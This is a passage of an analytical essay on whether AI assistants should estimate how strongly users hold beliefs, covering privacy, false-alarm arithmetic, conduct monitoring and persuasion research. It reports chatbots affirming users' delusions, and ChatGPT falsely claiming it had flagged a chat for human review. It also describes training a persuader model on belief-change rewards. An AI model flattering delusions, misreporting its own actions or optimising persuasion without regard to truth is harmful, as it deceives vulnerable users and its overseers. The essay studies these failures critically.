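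Letting users see the record of estimates about them answers most of the objection, as long as the record includes every estimate the company uses. This doesn't help if a linear probe makes estimates that never appear in the record, or if the company has already sold a wrong estimate. The GDPR generally requires companies to pass corrections on to those who received the data, but a correction can't undo a decision an insurer has already made using the wrong estimate.

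### Thinking aloud under observation

People use assistants to try out ideas they don't yet believe. Someone who is unsure about leaving a religion might argue one day for leaving and the next day for staying. If she knows that the assistant is estimating how strong her faith is, she may keep both arguments to herself.

The best-known evidence that people hold back when they are watched comes from research on government surveillance. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US monitoring. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Other events in 2013 could explain part of the fall, and a private company's estimate of what a user believes is less threatening than a police investigation.

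In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants talked about themselves with a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it reported less fear of disclosing things than those who believed a person was controlling it. This suggests that people speak more freely to software partly because they think nobody is judging them. Tracking how strongly users hold their beliefs could weaken that impression even if no employee ever read the estimates, though the experiment did not test this.

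Safeguards that help with other privacy objections can make users more guarded. Asking for consent tells the user that the assistant may estimate her beliefs, and a visible record reminds her each time she opens it. Hiding the tracker would avoid the reminder, but then she could not consent to it or correct its mistakes. If she found out later, she might become more guarded than if the company had told her at the start.

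Self-censorship would also make the estimates less accurate. Users who stop expressing doubts may seem to have none, and those who start hedging every sentence may seem less sure than they are. Researchers could measure the effect by telling a random group of users that a tracker is on, then comparing which subjects they raise, and how openly they discuss them, with what other users do.

Leaving the tracker off by default and limiting it to claims the user selects would reduce the problem. The migraine user might agree to record how sure she is about her supplement alongside her headache diary, but leave everything else she discusses untracked. She may still choose her words more carefully when the supplement comes up.

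## Whether an assistant should act on an estimate of conviction

Suppose the migraine user agrees to let an assistant track her belief in the supplement, and the estimate rises from 60 to 85. The assistant could offer another explanation for her improvement, tone down its praise for the supplement, or carry on as before. Acting could help her if she is more confident than her evidence justifies. But the estimate may be wrong, and even if it is right, she may not want an assistant to manage how sure she is.

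### What an estimate could add

The main reason to act is that a belief can harden gradually without new evidence, and checks on single messages miss this. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mostly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Sharma and colleagues grouped Claude conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and most of the groups showed escalation as the chats went on. Typically, the user looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it.

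User feedback doesn't expose the problem either. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their chats favorably, so a company can't find them by looking for complaints.

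An estimate of conviction could help fill that gap, but only if the assistant also knows whether the evidence has changed. The assistant can often judge this more easily than the migraine user's conviction, because much of her evidence is in the transcript. If the last twenty turns contain only praise for the supplement, the assistant should mention other explanations whether her conviction is at 60 or 85.

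An estimate might also prompt the assistant to correct its own influence. If a user became more certain because the assistant called a supplement a cure, the assistant has more reason to speak up than a bystander would, and it could tell her that it overstated the evidence. The correction might not last, though. When Luthra told models about their effect on a simulated user's confidence, they pushed back for only a few turns.

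The assistant could also match its explanation to how convinced she is. A sentence about coincidence might be enough if she is barely persuaded, but if she is nearly certain, she might need to hear why feeling better after taking a capsule doesn't show that the capsule worked. A guess that is typically off by 20 points is a weak basis for choosing between these replies. Asking "What makes you think it was the supplement?" would be more useful, because her answer would include her reasons.

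### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He spent about 300 hours over about three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which kept assuring him that the discovery was real. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and analyzed them in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

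Adler ran the transcripts through some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released earlier that year for studying emotional well-being in chats. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). To set a threshold for an alarm, a developer would also need to know how often the same classifiers flag conversations that go well. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on live chats at the time. Adler told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

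Both classifiers labeled what ChatGPT wrote and did not measure how sure Brooks was. Those labels would have been enough to show that something was wrong. An assistant that keeps telling a man he is a genius who can save the world is behaving badly whether he half believes it or is certain. The case is therefore a better argument for monitoring assistants than for tracking users' conviction.

Brooks's case also shows that an alarm is useless if nobody responds to it. When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. Brooks then wrote about the psychological harm to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

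Google's Gemini helped Brooks break free of the delusion. According to Longreads, Gemini could recognize the fantasy because Brooks presented the whole scenario in his first message instead of building it up over many prompts. Adler recommends that companies nudge people to end long chats and start new ones. A company could also have a fresh copy of the model review a user's central claim. Neither remedy requires estimating how strongly the user believes the claim.

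### Flagging the assistant or grading the user

Some of Sharma and colleagues' scales describe the assistant's conduct, and others describe the user. For reality distortion, "none" means the AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings, while "severe" means it confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information. The scale for value judgments mixes the two, since a conversation can be rated "severe" when the user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI. The ratings for vulnerability and emotional attachment describe the user's condition, and a conviction score also describes only the user.

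A developer can separate monitoring the assistant's replies from monitoring the user. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a monitor that looks for signs of a one-sided emotional bond by evaluating the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in turn. A developer could run only the reply evaluation, which would still read the user's messages as context but wouldn't need to produce or store a judgment about the user's mind.

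Monitoring an assistant's replies can also catch harm that a conviction score would miss. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him into a religious delusion that almost ended his life. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), ChatGPT persisted even when Lines told it he was worried he was delusional. A conviction tracker might have scored that message as a weakening of his belief, but if the account is accurate, a monitor of ChatGPT's replies should have raised its most urgent alarm at that point.

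Developers can use simulated users to test an assistant's conduct before release, without tracking anyone. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that some models resisted reinforcing delusions, and argues that developers of future systems should have to meet the standard those models set. But a high score before release doesn't guarantee good behavior in the product, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audits both the chat apps that people use and the APIs that developers use.

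Conduct monitors make mistakes too. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all but the severe ones. A conduct monitor would also miss a belief that hardens because of a friend, a video or a different chatbot while the assistant behaves well.

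### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users holds a belief that has become dangerously fixed. A tracker detects 90% of these users, which is its sensitivity, and correctly clears 99% of everyone else, which is its specificity. Among 100,000 users, 100 hold such a belief and the tracker flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people. The share of its alarms that are right is

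90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

About 11 of every 12 alarms are false, even though the tracker is very accurate by ordinary standards. The same tracker would do much better in a group where such beliefs are common, such as patients at a psychiatric clinic:

| Users with a dangerously fixed belief | Correct alarms per 100,000 users | False alarms per 100,000 users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
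| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The real rate may be close to the one in the first row. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, only about 6% of the tracker's alarms would be correct. OpenAI warns that its estimate could change significantly, and that detecting a useful share of rare cases means tolerating some false positives. With 800 million weekly users, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 8 million wrongly flagged people a week.

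A second check could help. If its errors were independent of the first, it would again flag 81 of the 100 affected users but only about 10 of the 999 users flagged by mistake, so 89% of the users flagged twice would be affected. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a novelist writing in the voice of a prophet could set off both checks for the same reason. Repeated checks can also add false alarms if a single alarm is enough to trigger a response. With independent errors, a weekly check would wrongly flag 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year.

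Whether to act on an alarm that is right 8% of the time depends on the action. Acting helps on balance only if the benefit of responding to a correct alarm is more than 11 times the harm of responding to a false one. Suggesting a break or offering another explanation could meet that condition, because either would do little harm to a wrongly flagged user. Locking the user's account or telling her family would be much harder to justify.

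The same arithmetic applies to monitors of the assistant, since Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in only 0.076% of conversations. But if a monitor flags a reply by mistake, the company only has to review that reply, and hasn't labeled a healthy person as delusional.

### Paternalism, faith and dissent

An assistant that tries to protect a user's judgment can end up replacing it. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even when this is well intended. The assistant can help the migraine user reason by telling her that her prescription changed the same week she started the supplement. But if it leaves out a trial that favors the supplement because she already seems too sure, it is withholding evidence to steer her belief.

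An assistant should share important facts whatever the user's conviction score. If a supplement interacts badly with a user's prescription, the assistant should tell her so whether her score is 20, 60 or 95. The score might reasonably affect the order or length of an explanation, but this is a smaller role than the case for tracking first suggests, because the most valuable warnings are ones that everyone in her situation should get.

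Firm certainty is also an ordinary part of religious faith. Someone might be completely sure for fifty years that God exists, whatever arguments she hears. A tracker designed to find fixed beliefs would flag her. Clinicians rate distress and disruption separately from conviction. An assistant should likewise base a suggestion of professional help on something other than the user's certainty, such as signs that she is frightened, has stopped sleeping or plans to hurt someone.

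This distinction can be difficult to draw. In one group of conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude told users who described themselves as prophets, chosen ones or divine beings that their claims were "CONFIRMED", without recommending professional help. Claude was clearly wrong to confirm something it couldn't know. But many religious traditions recognize callings, so it would also be wrong to recommend a psychiatrist to everyone who reports one. An assistant can tell believers and atheists alike that it has no way of knowing whether God has called someone.

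Judging political dissenters by their conviction carries a similar risk. An employee who is certain that her company is hiding a safety problem may sound paranoid until documents prove her right. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated a fixed wish to reform society as a symptom. A chatbot's private estimate is far less dangerous than confinement in a hospital, but a government could use a system that flags firm disagreement with official accounts to find dissenters. Legal limits on such inferences vary by country.

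### Belief readings as a reward for persuasion

A measure of how far someone's belief has moved can be used to train a program to move it further. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated listener in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. One language model tried to persuade another to accept a proposal in settings such as healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships.

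After each of the listener's replies, the software copied the conversation and asked the listener three yes-or-no questions in the copy. These were whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. For each question, the software subtracted the model's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three results is the belief reading *B*, which lies between −1 and 1. The reward for the persuader's latest message was

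(*B*<sub>now</sub> − *B*<sub>before</sub>) / 2.

The reward for each message was half the change in the reading, so if a message raised the reading from −0.2 to 0.4, the reward was 0.3. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to half the difference between the last reading and the first. Liu and colleagues rewarded the change instead of the level so that the persuader would get no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start. They added a reward for the outcome, from +3 if the listener accepted the proposal to −3 if it refused, and an adjustment based on an LLM judge's score.

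In tests on 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the belief readings and 25.8% for the best model without this training. The trained persuader had only 4 billion parameters, while the models without this training included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusal rates were similar, and the others differed mainly in failing more often to get a decision.

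The experiment doesn't show that the method works on people. The same model, Qwen3-14B, played the listener in training and in the main test, so the persuader could have learned what works on that model. Liu and colleagues found that the persuader's skill carried over to other listeners, but those were language models too. Earlier tests in the PersuasionTrace project showed that language models can respond very strongly to repetition alone.

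A company can't directly observe the probabilities a customer assigns to her beliefs, but it could use a conviction tracker's estimates instead. Random errors in those estimates would matter less in training an assistant than in helping an individual user, because they average out over thousands of conversations. A tracker too inaccurate to help the migraine user could therefore still be accurate enough to train an assistant that sells to her. If the errors were systematic, the assistant might learn to make people sound convinced instead of convincing them, but customers might still buy the capsules.

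Liu and colleagues list counseling, public health and crisis de-escalation as uses for persuasion, and an assistant that helps someone accept a needed treatment could do a lot of good. But none of the three questions is about whether the proposal is true or good for the listener. The reward formula has an option to subtract points when the listener feels pressured, though the reported experiments didn't use it.

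A conviction score alone is also a poor guide to how an assistant should explain something. The simulator's listeners resist for four reasons: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, dislike of being pressured, or mixed feelings. Two users who both score 85 could therefore need quite different replies. Evidence may help a user with a firm belief, while one who dislikes pressure may need the assistant to leave the choice to her.

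### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and its *Model Release Notes* record several changes that bear on false beliefs. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, asking models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model can follow this guidance without estimating exactly how sure the user is.

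OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contains two further commitments. OpenAI intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit the user. It also promises never to use system messages, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. These commitments should rule out a version of ChatGPT that makes users surer of a supplement because the manufacturer has paid for it. The promise about system messages doesn't cover a supplement company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model, though OpenAI has separate usage policies for such customers.

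OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet it. The document also covers only the model, not the rest of the product, such as memory and monitoring, so its promises about how ChatGPT answers don't apply to what OpenAI infers or stores.

In its October 2025 tests, OpenAI mostly graded ChatGPT's replies. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the desired behavior, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the definitions and the test. Clinicians who judged replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about the right response.

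OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for cases in which risk emerges over time. A specialized model writes short factual notes about relevant earlier parts of a conversation. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI limits what the notes cover, deletes them after a while, and lets ChatGPT use them only if a conversation raises a serious safety concern. They aren't meant for personalization or long-term memory. The notes show that a company can use context from earlier messages without intending to build a permanent profile, though they don't score conviction.

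Anthropic's published audit of 1.5 million conversations found that potentially disempowering chats became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though Anthropic doesn't know why. It now suggests studying such patterns in individual users, which would require linking conversations that the audit kept separate. According to Longreads, Anthropic has also worked on having Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. Unlike treating a theory critically, which concerns Claude's own reasoning, detecting a mood shift requires a judgment about the user.

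### Five policies compared

A developer could choose among at least five policies, or combine some of them:

| Policy | Benefit | Likely errors | Potential for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | Creates no scores; everyone can still get the same evidence and warnings | Misses slow changes and the assistant's own drift | Low, though stored chats can be scored later |
| Asking the user openly | Gives her own rating and her reasons | She may shade her answer or stick to an earlier one | Moderate if the company reuses her answers; she can decline |
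| Temporary estimates | Could detect a belief hardening over a conversation | Large errors for individuals; mostly false alarms for rare problems | Moderate while the estimate exists |
| Monitoring only the assistant's conduct | Detects flattery and false confirmation, which the developer can correct | Flags some harmless agreement; misses influences from elsewhere | Fairly low, though the monitor still reads chats |
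| Lasting profiles | Can follow a belief for months | Old estimates become wrong and may keep affecting replies | High: a record of what persuades someone, open to theft, sale or court orders |

Monitoring the assistant's conduct should be the default because it best balances privacy with the ability to detect harm. The Brooks transcripts show that existing tools can detect serious misconduct, and the developer can respond by correcting the assistant rather than the user. Tracking nothing would be better for privacy, but the company would be unable to notice that its assistant was confirming delusions.

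Asking openly is the best choice when the answer would change the reply. If the migraine user is deciding whether to replace her prescription with the supplement, the assistant can ask how sure she is and what would change her mind. If she only wants to know whether to take the capsule with food, the assistant doesn't need to ask.

Temporary estimates of conviction are defensible when a user may be in serious danger and the response is mild enough to be harmless if the alarm is false. The software should delete them soon afterward and never use them for sales or advertising. A developer who wants to use them more widely should randomly assign consenting users to an assistant with these estimates or to one that monitors only conduct. Wider use would be justified only if the estimates improved something that matters to users, such as the accuracy of their beliefs or how they feel about their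 decisions a month later, and a fall in conviction alone wouldn't count.

Lasting profiles that a company infers are the hardest to defend, because the errors and the opportunities for manipulation last as long as the profile. If the migraine user rated her own certainty each week in her headache diary, she would get much of the same benefit and could delete the record whenever she liked.
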